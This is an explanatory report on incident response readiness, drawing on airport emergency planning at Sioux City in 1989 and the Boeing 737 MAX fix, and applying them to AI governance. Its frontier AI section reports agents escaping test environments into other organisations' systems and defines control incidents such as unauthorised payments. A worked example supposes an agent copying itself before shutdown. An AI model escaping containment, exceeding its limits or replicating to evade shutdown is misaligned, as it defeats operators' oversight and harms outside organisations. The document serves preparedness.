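# Incident response readiness in safety-critical industries and what AI governance can borrow from it

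## What incident response plans and corrective action are

An incident response plan sets out in writing, in advance, who does what when something goes wrong. Airports, nuclear plants and offshore drilling companies keep such plans because an accident leaves little time to work out who is allowed to shut a machine down or where the spare pump is. Corrective action is the slower work of finding the cause afterwards and fixing it so that the same failure does not happen again. An organisation can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a restaurant may put out a kitchen fire in a minute but have another the next month because it did not fix the cause.

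The restaurant is a convenient place to learn the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | In a restaurant kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which a system causes harm or breaks through a limit meant to prevent harm | The oil in a deep fryer catches fire and burns a cook |
| Near miss | An event that did not become an incident but could easily have done so | The oil starts to smoke, and a cook who happens to be passing switches the fryer off |
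| Incident response plan | A document, written in advance, on who does what when someone detects an incident | A sheet by the door: the head cook cuts the gas, a waiter clears the dining room |
| Trigger | An observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a given response | Flames above the rim of the fryer mean that everybody leaves |
| Drill | A rehearsal of the plan, from a discussion around a table to a full-scale exercise | The staff practise clearing the room on a quiet Monday |
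| Readiness | The proven ability to carry out the plan, as distinct from having written it | The staff have cleared the room in two minutes, and the extinguisher worked at its last test |
| Root cause analysis | An inquiry into why a failure was possible, beyond its immediate cause | The thermostat stuck, and nobody had booked a service since the old manager left |

Fields define "incident" differently. US computer security law, for instance, includes events that put a system in imminent jeopardy, some of which an airline would file as near misses. Incident counts from different industries are therefore hard to compare.

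### The stages of handling an incident

The standard model for responding to computer incidents is SP 800-61r3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect make up the preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. NIST's guidance on the subject goes back to 1991, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases, with lessons at the end, which suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and most were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the 2025 edition recommends passing on lessons as soon as anyone learns them.

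*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) divides incident response more simply, into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. NIST wrote this set of ten voluntary practices for AI companies with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The five names are easy to remember, but SP 800-61r3 supplies most of the detail. For example, ransomware might hit a small firm, locking its files so that the attackers can demand payment.

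Preparation included everything the firm did before the incident, such as making and testing backups, keeping logs of activity on its machines, and writing down which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Nobody can write a detailed procedure for every situation, so Nelson and colleagues suggest covering the most common kinds of incident and the few tasks that may become urgent in any emergency, such as rebuilding the system everyone uses to log in.

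Detection begins with far more data than people can read. Monitoring software filters it, and staff review what remains. Someone then compares it with written criteria and, if it meets them, declares an incident, which starts the response plan. The monitoring has to be sensitive enough to catch ransomware before it spreads, without producing more false alarms than staff can handle.

Once the firm has declared an incident, responders prioritize it by risk rather than order of arrival. They contain the damage, for instance by isolating infected machines, then investigate and remove what the attacker left behind. Containment and investigation can conflict. Some teams let an intruder continue inside a sealed-off environment to gather evidence, but Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous because the intruder may reach other systems. They also warn against a superficial search,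 since a firm that checks only the machines it already knows about may let the incident continue on others.

Recovery means returning to normal operation without reintroducing the problem. The firm checks that its backups are clean before restoring from them, fixes the root cause before putting the machines back into use, and monitors them afterwards. It uses set criteria to decide when to declare the incident over, and writes an account of what happened.

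SP 800-61r3 has no separate stage for reporting and includes it in both Respond and Recover. The three agencies list reporting last and divide it into dealing with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public. This order is a little misleading, because the first notification is often due before the response ends.

### Response, reporting and information sharing

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes incident response, incident reporting and information sharing by purpose, timing and direction in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). People often use the three terms interchangeably. In incident response, the organisation's own teams and the people affected work in real time to contain an incident and recover from it. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public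 authority within a fixed period after the event, and it usually goes one way. Information sharing is a continuous exchange in all directions among companies, researchers and governments, so that others can avoid the same problems.

In the restaurant, the cook responds to the fire by smothering the flames. The owner reports it when she notifies the safety inspectorate the next day, and she shares information when she tells other restaurant owners that this model of fryer has a thermostat that sticks. She could do both well even if the response had failed and the kitchen had burned down.

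FMF draws the same lesson for AI and warns governments not to assume that a duty to report incidents can replace the ability to respond to them. It also advises against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. FMF's members would have to meet those deadlines, so the second piece of advice serves their interests. The first is sound regardless of who gives it, because a regulator learns from a punctual report that something happened, but learns much less about whether the company could have stopped it sooner.

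### Containment, corrective action and preventive action

Containment stops an incident from doing further harm, before anyone has found or fixed its cause. When a restaurant's fryer catches fire, for example, the cook turns off the gas and puts a lid on the fryer. Corrective action removes the cause of a fault that has already appeared. The owner has an electrician replace the fryer's thermostat and sets up a yearly service. Preventive action removes the cause of a fault that has not yet appeared. During the same visit, the electrician notices a worn cable on the freezer and changes it, although it has never given trouble.

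The last two terms, corrective action and preventive action, come from quality management, and *Corrective Action vs. Preventive Action*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), notes that people often misunderstand them. Under the international standard ISO 9000, preventive action is meant to prevent occurrence and corrective action to prevent recurrence, in the wording reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Preventive action*. ANSI explains that ISO 9000 also has a narrower term, correction, for fixing the fault itself without addressing its cause. Scrubbing the soot off the fryer and relighting it would be a correction. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary has nearly the same definitions, so nuclear engineers and railway inspectors can understand each other when they use these terms.

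If a manufacturer has sold ten thousand identical fryers, one fire may reveal a fault in all of them. Replacing the thermostat in the other 9,999 is still corrective action, even though none of those has caught fire. Aircraft makers and medical device companies are in the same situation after a first failure. Delay is most tempting at this stage, because people have to contain a fire immediately but can keep postponing the repair of a known fault in a fryer that still works.

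### Frontier AI developers and control incidents

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models increasingly work as agents: given a goal and a set of tools, they carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for AI to become part of ordinary incident response practice. The same month Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, made the case for emergency protocols in the event that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 at which Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, asked whether SP 800-61r3 was enough. Within months the question was a practical one, because agents from several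 developers had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists an update of SP 800-61 and new resources for model developers' readiness among the work still to do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use where in May they wrote "AI".)

SP 800-61r3 fits AI imperfectly because it was written with attackers in mind. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore define a separate category, the control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits or oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, unlike the computer system targeted in a cybersecurity incident. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network unasked, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control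 incident without hacking anything. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so the event is not a control incident.

Most large developers also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and handle severe risks from its models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares the core of these policies with China's four-phase emergency response framework and finds that it corresponds to two of the phases, prevention and monitoring. That core seems to leave out most of what a company does once an incident is under way.

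### What a plan can shorten

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent begins taking one harmful action a minute. The company needs 60 minutes to notice, 30 to decide to stop the agent and 10 to shut it down. The number of harmful actions is the rate multiplied by the total delay, so the agent takes 100. If the company had authorized the engineer on duty in advance to stop an agent without asking anyone, the decision would take 5 minutes and the total would fall to 75. If better monitoring also cut detection to 10 minutes, the total would be 25.

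| | Detection | Decision | Shutdown | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 60 min | 30 min | 10 min | 100 |
| Authority granted in advance | 60 min | 5 min | 10 min | 75 |
| Authority and faster detection | 10 min | 5 min | 10 min | 25 |

A written plan can shorten the decision almost by itself, since the delay comes from people looking for someone senior and arguing about whether the matter is serious. But even if the engineer had decided instantly, 70 actions would still have occurred, while faster detection with the same slow decision would have cut the total to 50. Detection requires a monitoring system and someone watching it, even at three in the morning, and shutdown requires a switch that works. A plan can call for both but cannot supply them. Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, says that teams that respond well "did the governance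 work when it was boring" (Saul, 2026). He recommends working out in advance what a company can isolate without breaking its own services.

This calculation makes the slow responses look better than they are, because it treats the agent's activity as constant. If the agent starts a second copy of itself after 30 minutes, and the copy acts at the same rate until the shutdown stops both, the first two totals rise to 170 and 120. The third stays at 25 because the fast response ends before the copy is made.

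A response plan can't prevent the actions an agent takes before it is shut down. If the first of the 25 actions makes an irreversible payment or sends a confidential file to a stranger, a fast shutdown afterwards helps little, and the company needed a limit that made the action impossible. An engineer with five minutes to decide will also sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong, and if her managers reprimand her for it, the next decision will take 30 minutes again.

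### Five questions for every case

Whether an organisation was ready comes down to five questions, which apply to an airport as well as to an AI company.

1. *What triggers the response?* Nelson and colleagues advise declaring an incident when events meet defined criteria. A criterion such as "serious" only moves the argument to the worst possible moment.
2. *Who has authority to act?* The person who sees the problem first is seldom the person who may stop an expensive operation. Nelson and colleagues note that leadership may keep decisions such as shutting down critical services for itself, in which case it matters how fast anyone can reach the leadership.
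3. *What have people rehearsed?* In a tabletop exercise, according to Jamk's *What is a cyber exercise*, a Finnish university's teaching page, staff talk through a scenario and deploy no equipment. Operations-based exercises, as FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency, defines them, involve actual reactions such as mobilising people and resources. FEMA keeps the word "drill" for a test of one specific function. A tabletop exercise can expose a muddle over who is in charge, but it will not reveal a flat battery.
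4. *What equipment or tools stand ready?* This covers fire engines and spare pumps, and in computing tested backups and software that isolates a machine automatically.
5. *Who checks that someone made the fix?* Nelson and colleagues want root causes dealt with before a system returns to use. For judging an incident response programme as a whole they mention self-assessment, assessment by a third party and independent audit. The choice matters a good deal, since a company that marks its own work can record a fix as complete when it has only been promised.

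## Airport and airline emergency plans: the Sioux City crash of 1989

On 19 July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 carrying 296 people lost all its flight controls over Iowa and crash-landed 44 minutes later at Sioux City, where the emergency services had rehearsed an airliner crash less than two years before. The official account, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), lists 111 deaths. Another passenger died of his injuries 31 days after the crash, too late for the official count, so 184 people survived.

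### Thirty-five minutes of warning

The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and the pilots could land with only one working. There was no manual backup. At 37,000 feet a fan disk in the tail engine broke apart. Fragments cut the lines of two systems, and the engine tore away parts of the third as it broke up. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had all considered the loss of all three systems so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it.

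The pilots found they could steer roughly by giving the two remaining engines different amounts of thrust. An off-duty DC-10 instructor came forward from first class and worked the throttles. The aircraft kept turning right and its nose rose and fell about once a minute, so nobody on the ground knew where it would come down.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:16 | The tail engine breaks apart |
| 15:20 | The crew asks air traffic control for emergency help |
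| 15:25 | The Sioux City tower alerts the airport's fire service and the county |
| 15:34 | The tower expects a landing about five miles south of the airport, and city fire engines drive that way |
| 15:38 | The fire engines learn that the crew will try for the airport, and head there |
| 15:47 | The tower names runway 31, and the airport's fire trucks line up along it |
| 15:59 | The tower warns that the aircraft is coming in on runway 22, a closed runway, with some of the trucks in its path |
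| 16:00 | The aircraft touches down |

The captain, Alfred Haynes, wrote in an account for the Flight Safety Foundation that the emergency services declared "alert 3", the level for an aircraft that has already crashed, while his was still in the air (Haynes, 1991). If he had landed safely, a few dozen people would have lost an afternoon, but if the emergency services had waited for the crash, they would have lost most of their warning time.

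The right wing struck first. The aircraft broke up, and the largest section of the cabin came to rest upside down and burning in a cornfield.

### The rescue and the water truck

Thirty-four ambulances and nine helicopters responded. The ambulances came from more than 28 agencies, some of them 60 miles away. By 17:30 all the victims had left the airport for the city's two hospitals. The first reached an emergency room 16 minutes after the crash, according to Midwest Medical Edition's *What we learned from… Flight 232*. Accounts differ on the number of critically injured. *Disaster Planning Pays Off at Sioux City Air Crash* (Hildreth, 1989) puts it at about 40, all taken to hospital within 45 minutes. *EMS Response to a Major Aircraft Incident* (Kerns and Anderson, 1990) reports that 59 were admitted in critical condition and that everyone injured was under treatment within an hour and 45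 minutes.

The firefighting went less well. US airports keep fire equipment to suit the aircraft that normally use them, and no DC-10 was scheduled to land at Sioux City. An airport with scheduled DC-10 flights would have needed more than twice as much extinguishing agent. The first truck covered the cabin in foam, and the NTSB believed this helped people escape if they could walk. That truck had run out of water by 16:04, and the second ran out at 16:10. Firefighters then connected a supply truck to refill both, but no water came because a two-inch plastic stiffener inside its suction hose had turned sideways and blocked the flow.

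City fire engines took over at 16:18. Nobody had sprayed the fuselage for about ten minutes before that, and the fire grew and then spread into the cabin. Thirty-five people died of smoke inhalation, 24 of them without injuries from the impact. The NTSB could not determine whether firefighters could have rescued anyone, because conditions were getting worse so fast. The seven-foot corn also hid passengers from the firefighters and left some survivors unable to find their way out. The FAA allowed farming on airport land and had no guidance on fighting fires in crops.

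Staff at Tyndall Air Force Base had found the same fault in the same type of truck in February 1989, but the Air Force took no immediate action until after the crash, five months later. Sioux City's airport had held a drill as recently as 16 June, but a drill can leave out the step that would reveal a bad hose. No federal rule required airports to test fire equipment regularly at full capacity. The NTSB recommended full-capacity tests before a truck enters service and at regular intervals afterwards.

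### Preparation, luck and skill

The county held its full-scale drill on 10 October 1987. By Haynes's account, the organisers imagined a wide-body airliner, a type that did not serve Sioux City, crashing on the closed runway, which is roughly what happened in 1989. He puts the number of the drill's pretend survivors at 150, while the NTSB records the evacuation of about 90 casualties. Gary Brown, the director of emergency services, was not satisfied with the exercise, so he revised the plan, brought in more services and drew surrounding communities into a mutual aid scheme. These changes probably mattered more than the drill itself, since they help explain why so many outside ambulances came when called.

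Haynes acknowledges that luck helped. The weather was good and the land was flat. Both hospitals were changing shifts, so they had double their usual staff. It was also the one day of the month when the 185th Iowa Air National Guard was on duty, with 285 trained people at the airport. McCarroll, Ursano and colleagues report in *Community consultation following a major air disaster* that the Guard's members became the primary rescue workers. At three in the morning, far fewer people would have been available to carry out the same plan.

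The warning time came from the crew, who kept a nearly uncontrollable aircraft flying. Investigators later asked other DC-10 pilots to fly the same profile in a simulator. The pilots could control speed, direction or rate of descent separately, but hardly ever all at once, and the NTSB concluded that no training could teach crews to land safely in that condition. It did see value in a more general kind of training called cockpit resource management, which United had taught its crews since 1980 and which encourages a captain to use everyone's knowledge instead of deciding alone. Haynes thought this was the best preparation he had. He wrote that the people in the cockpit had 103 years of flying experience between them, but none of them had ever flown an aircraft that way.

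Nobody can say how many people survived because of each of these causes, but preparation on the ground could make a difference mainly to the people trapped in the smoke and to the 47 with serious injuries. Apart from the 35 who died of smoke, everyone in the official count died of injuries from the impact, which no fire service could have prevented.

### Whether drills improve outcomes

Emergency workers at Sioux City told the NTSB that their training had been a "tremendous asset", and Hildreth credits annual disaster drills and traffic control planned in advance. These are opinions from people close to a successful response. Measuring what the drills added would require a similar crash near a similar city that had not held any, and airliner crashes are too rare to provide that comparison.

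In March 2017 health services in Manchester, England, held two emergency exercises, a tabletop discussion with 108 participants and an operations-based exercise with 187 simulated casualties. On 22 May a terrorist bomb at the Manchester Arena killed 22 people and left 116 needing medical treatment. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers, 79 of whom had responded to the bombing, and interviewed 21 for *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020). Those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. They knew the plan better and had practised something similar, and they said it helped that the exercise was recent.

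The study calls this "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. That seems too strong, because its main measures were people's own views of their training, equipment and performance. The respondents were volunteers, and the staff who attended exercises may already have been keener or more senior. The study did not compare patients' survival.

Wider reviews suggest much the same. The 2023 *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covered 29 papers and supported exercises, but called for more rigorous evaluation. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (2014) reports that countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa believed joint exercises had improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. That fits Sioux City, where the hose failed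 even though people knew their jobs and whom to call.

So there is little evidence that drills save lives, and the case for them rests partly on their low cost. Denver's airport, which handled 53 million passengers in 2014, assigned two full-time employees and a manager to exercises, according to a case example from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering.

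### What airports and airlines must prepare today

Section 139.325 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR) requires an airport to review its emergency plan at least once every 12 months with everyone who has a part in it. Class I airports, which can take scheduled flights by large airliners, must also hold a full-scale exercise at least every 36 months. The three-year interval already applied in 1989. The 185th Air Refueling Wing's *Mass causality exercise tests abilities and builds partnerships* describes how hospitals, the Red Cross, the Guard and local fire departments have continued to take part in exercises at Sioux City.

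Canada requires its main international airports to do this every two years and others every four. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2022) also require that the scenario relate to a major aircraft accident and that fire, police and medical services actually deploy. If the Manchester staff were right that a recent exercise helps most, three or four years is a long gap, and anyone hired since the last exercise may never have practised.

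Airlines have a looser duty. Section 5.27, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Coordination of emergency response planning*, applies to companies that must run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. Where emergency procedures are necessary, the company needs a response plan that delegates emergency authority, assigns responsibilities to employees and fits with the plans of the organisations the company works with. The accountable executive must approve the plan, but Section 5.27 itself does not require anyone to rehearse it. Annex 19 of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, sets a similar coordination duty for airlines worldwide.

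Flight 232 illustrates why lines of authority matter. United's flight operations staff wanted the crew to consider Lincoln, Nebraska, because of the winds and because the plane needed a longer runway. A dispatcher relayed their request at 15:54, six minutes before the crash, and the crew never replied.

Airlines must also plan for passengers' families. United had only six staff at Sioux City, so it flew in others. Haynes writes that by the next morning every passenger's family had at least one employee to help them. Congress made such help compulsory in 1996, after the ValuJet and TWA crashes, according to a later House report (U.S. Congress, 1997). Each airline now files a plan with the Secretary of Transportation and the chairman of the NTSB. The plan must include a toll-free number and staff to answer it, and must cover how families are notified and how the airline shares its passenger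 list, according to CustomsMobile's *Plans to address needs of families of passengers involved in aircraft accidents*. After a fatal airline accident that the NTSB investigates, its chairman names an agency employee as director of family support, under the law reproduced in OpenJurist's *Assistance to families of passengers involved in aircraft accidents*.

### Notice and evidence

Part 830 of the federal transport regulations requires an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately, by the fastest means available, of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls. The operator must file a written report within ten days of an accident. It must also preserve the wreckage, the recorders and the maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Until then, people may move wreckage only to free the injured or trapped, to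 protect the wreckage from further damage or to protect the public, and they should first photograph or sketch it where possible.

In 1989 the NTSB's headquarters learned of the emergency within minutes, while the aircraft was still flying. A team was already standing by when news of the crash came. The team reached Sioux City at 1 a.m. the next day.

The decisive evidence turned up in October, when two large pieces of the fan disk were found in cornfields about where the engine had failed. Under a microscope, the broken surface showed fine ridges left by a growing crack. Their number roughly matched the disk's 15,503 flights, so the crack had started very early in the disk's life. It began at a flaw in the titanium. A discoloured patch showed that the crack was already nearly half an inch long at United's last inspection, 760 flights before the crash, but the inspectors had missed it.

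### An investigator separate from the regulator

The FAA had certified the DC-10, approved United's maintenance programme and written the rules on fire equipment and crops at airports. If it had also run the investigation, it would have been judging its own decisions. The NTSB's mandate under a 1974 law includes evaluating how well government agencies protect safety, and the NTSB criticised the FAA on several points in its report on the crash.

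Although the NTSB was independent, United, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, and the unions all took part in the field investigation because they had knowledge the NTSB needed. The board's majority named United's inspection failure as the probable cause. One member, Jim Burnett, dissented and also blamed the engine maker for the defective disk and the aircraft maker for a design that left the controls exposed to flying fragments. He said that the FAA had contributed by accepting the manufacturer's assurance that the chance of such damage was extremely remote.

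The drawback of this separation is that the NTSB can only recommend changes. Only the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes a repair or inspection compulsory, and it did so for the fan disks that September. The FAA has disagreed with the NTSB on other matters, including child seats. Flight 232 carried four small children without seats of their own. Their parents held them on the floor for the landing, and one of the children died. In May 1990 the NTSB asked the FAA to require child seats. The FAA decided against it in 2005, on the grounds that some families would drive rather than pay for another ticket, and driving is more dangerous.

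## Fixing a known fault in time: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliners of a new type, the Boeing 737 MAX, crashed less than five months apart while the same software was pushing their noses down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. By then the FAA had known of the fault for four months, had told pilots how to handle it, and was waiting for Boeing to rewrite the software.

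### How a discovered fault becomes a compulsory fix

The process usually starts with the manufacturer. Section 21.3 of the federal aviation regulations, which the repair-station association ARSA (2023) reprints for training, requires companies that hold the approval for an aircraft's design to report any failure, malfunction or defect that they determine has led to one of a list of dangerous occurrences. They must report within 24 hours of making that determination, so a company that investigates slowly can report late without breaking the rule.

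FAA engineers then estimate the risk to the whole fleet using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes the calculation for faults that occur at random. Engineers multiply the number of failures expected over the fleet's remaining life by the probability that a failure leads to a bad outcome and by the severity of that outcome. The FAA must issue at least an airworthiness directive if the result is above 0.02, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

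Such a directive covers every aircraft of a given design and can require a repair, an inspection or a change of procedure. The FAA normally publishes a draft and invites comments first. In an emergency, it sends the directive directly to the aircraft's owners, and the directive takes effect immediately. The most drastic step is grounding, which forbids the aircraft to fly. Grounding contains the danger completely but costs airlines a lot of money, so the FAA has a strong reason to look for a milder measure.

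### One sensor and a missing page in the manual

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the aircraft met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. On Lion Air Flight 610, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring the nose back up.

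MCAS could push the plane's nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. To keep it from restarting, they had to cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two other switches. Few pilots knew that MCAS existed. Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 for permission to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed.

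The Lion Air aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the evening before the crash. According to Indonesia's final accident report, the crew on that flight, with a third pilot riding in the cockpit, switched off the stabilizer motor and flew on to Jakarta. Their entry in the maintenance log mentioned neither the cutoff nor the stall warning that had shaken the captain's controls throughout the flight. The mechanics therefore never learned how serious the near miss had been, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

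### The emergency directive

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Airlines had three days to add a procedure to their flight manuals for a stabiliser that moved by itself. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) puts the cost at one hour's work, or $85, for each of 45 US aircraft, and calls the measure "interim action". It was a containment measure, and the corrective action would be new software.

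Neither document named MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of these months. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. FAA engineers had included MCAS in their draft, but a manager took it out. The FAA later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when they needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser, not diagnose its cause.

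That reasoning has some merit, since the same two switches stop the stabiliser whatever is moving it. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that an MCAS failure looked quite different to pilots from the runaway stabiliser they had trained for. She thought the directive's long list of possible symptoms did little to help them identify the failure, and she objected that the directive required no training.

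Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked. On 27 November its officials met the American Airlines pilots' union and said they expected to finish the new software in "maybe six weeks-ish".

### An estimate of 15 crashes

On 3 December the FAA completed its risk estimate. It expected 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. That was 770 times the level at which a directive becomes compulsory. The FAA had issued its directive almost four weeks earlier, although The Columbian presents it as a response to this estimate. The House committee understood the estimate to assume that pilots already had the new instructions.

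An FAA review board considered the estimate on 11 December, and the MAX kept flying. The agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, later told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. The FAA refused to tell the committee who had known about the estimate.

The calculation assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS misfired. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that in a different case he had asked several FAA pilots for such a figure, received wildly different answers and settled on 1 in 100 from his own experience. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". The FAA had one recognised expert in TARAM. The National Academies found that TARAM had no proper way to assess how reliably crews perform and no guidance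 on dealing with uncertainty.

Boeing had evidence that the 1 in 100 figure was too optimistic. FAA guidance allowed pilots four seconds to recognise a runaway stabiliser and react. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing had also made its assumptions without considering the many alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at once.

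### The risk before the planned fix

The committee's report translates the estimate into one crash every two years. That is the average for a full fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, and far fewer were flying that winter. The risk the FAA was accepting until July 2019 takes a separate calculation:

1. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years makes 144,000 aircraft-years.
2. Dividing 15.4 crashes by 144,000 gives about 0.000107 crashes per aircraft-year, or one crash in roughly 9,350 aircraft-years.
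3. With 387 aircraft flying, the seven months from December to July make about 226 aircraft-years.
4. Multiplying 226 by 0.000107 gives 0.024 expected crashes, or about one chance in 41.

The figure of 387 is the fleet's size in March 2019. Boeing was delivering about 35 aircraft a month, so it is also close to the seven-month average. The 30-year fleet life is less certain. Good Morning America puts it at about 45 years, which would lower the risk to one in 62.

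By the FAA's numbers, a crash before July was unlikely, but at about 190 deaths per crash, the expected toll was between four and five people. Some regulators might accept that risk for a few months to avoid grounding a fleet, though few passengers would have agreed to it.

The result depends almost entirely on how the pilots respond. If a malfunction would cause a crash only when the crew failed to handle it, and 1 in 100 crews would fail, the FAA was expecting two or three malfunctions before July. The expected number of crashes then rises in direct proportion to the share of crews who fail.

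| Crews who fail to react properly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.024 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.2 |

### The second crash

In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only by reading about it. According to the House committee, the FAA described the Lion Air crash to two of the committee's senior members on 14 February as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between that crash and 10 March, when a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines 302 failed just after take-off and the plane crashed.

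According to the Ethiopian investigators' reports, the crew at first followed the directive and cut off the stabiliser's motor. But the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand, so they switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but disputed that it had made the aircraft unrecoverable. In its view, a crew who had managed speed and trim according to the existing procedures could have saved the flight.

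A single crash cannot refute an estimate that gave it a 1-in-41 chance, but it is evidence for estimates that made a crash more likely. If half of all crews failed, the chance of at least one crash before July was about 70 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent under the FAA's assumption that 1 in 100 would fail. The crash was therefore about 30 times more likely under the higher failure rate. MCAS is also known to have misfired on three flights, two of which crashed. Three flights are a tiny sample, and the first crash drew attention to the fault, but this record still makes a failure rate of 1 in 100 very hard to believe.

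An estimate of how often pilots will fail has to include the pilots who make mistakes, so the NTSB's point about the crew does not justify the number.

A better estimate may not have grounded the MAX. The FAA already had a figure far above its own threshold, and its head of safety, Bahrami, did not know the details. He defended the decision to the committee's staff by saying that "pilots are part of the system". Someone who holds that view may see a high crash estimate as a reason to remind pilots of the procedure, which the FAA had already done. The National Academies recommended independent review of such estimates and stressed that the head of the agency must see and understand them.

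### Three days in March

On 11 March the FAA told other countries that it had no data to act on. By the next day China, Australia, Britain, France and Germany, among others, had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA repeated that it saw no basis for grounding the plane. On the morning of 13 March Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths. Boeing also had a part from the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were retracted, the only position in which MCAS operates. Bahrami went straight to the acting administrator, and the FAA grounded the fleet at three that afternoon.

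The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA had waited so it could get and interpret better data, and had not overruled its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The regulators who acted first had less data on the same crash, but they required evidence that the MAX was safe, rather than evidence that it was unsafe, as the FAA did. The inspector general also recommended that the FAA write down how it decides whether to ground a fleet, HSToday reports. Without a trigger fixed in advance, officials had to decide what counted as enough evidence while the planes were still carrying passengers.

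The grounding lasted 20 months. A new FAA directive replaced the 2018 instructions to pilots and required new flight control software, changes to wiring, a test of the angle sensors and a check flight for each aircraft. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that reviewers identified seven safety issues, which expanded the work well beyond the original fix. But a plan to keep flying until July 2019 still depended on a delivery date that nobody could guarantee, and the FAA's interim directive had no expiry date.

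### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Nobody was seriously hurt. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive grounding 171 similar aircraft, before anyone had established why the panel came off.

The FAA had an easier decision in 2024 than in 2018. Mechanics could inspect each door plug and return sound aircraft to service one by one, and FAA (2024) announced an approved inspection procedure on 24 January. In 2018 every MAX carried the same software, so no inspection could have identified safe aircraft, and a grounding would have had no foreseeable end. The FAA may also have acted quickly in 2024 because it remembered 2019, but one case can't separate the two explanations.

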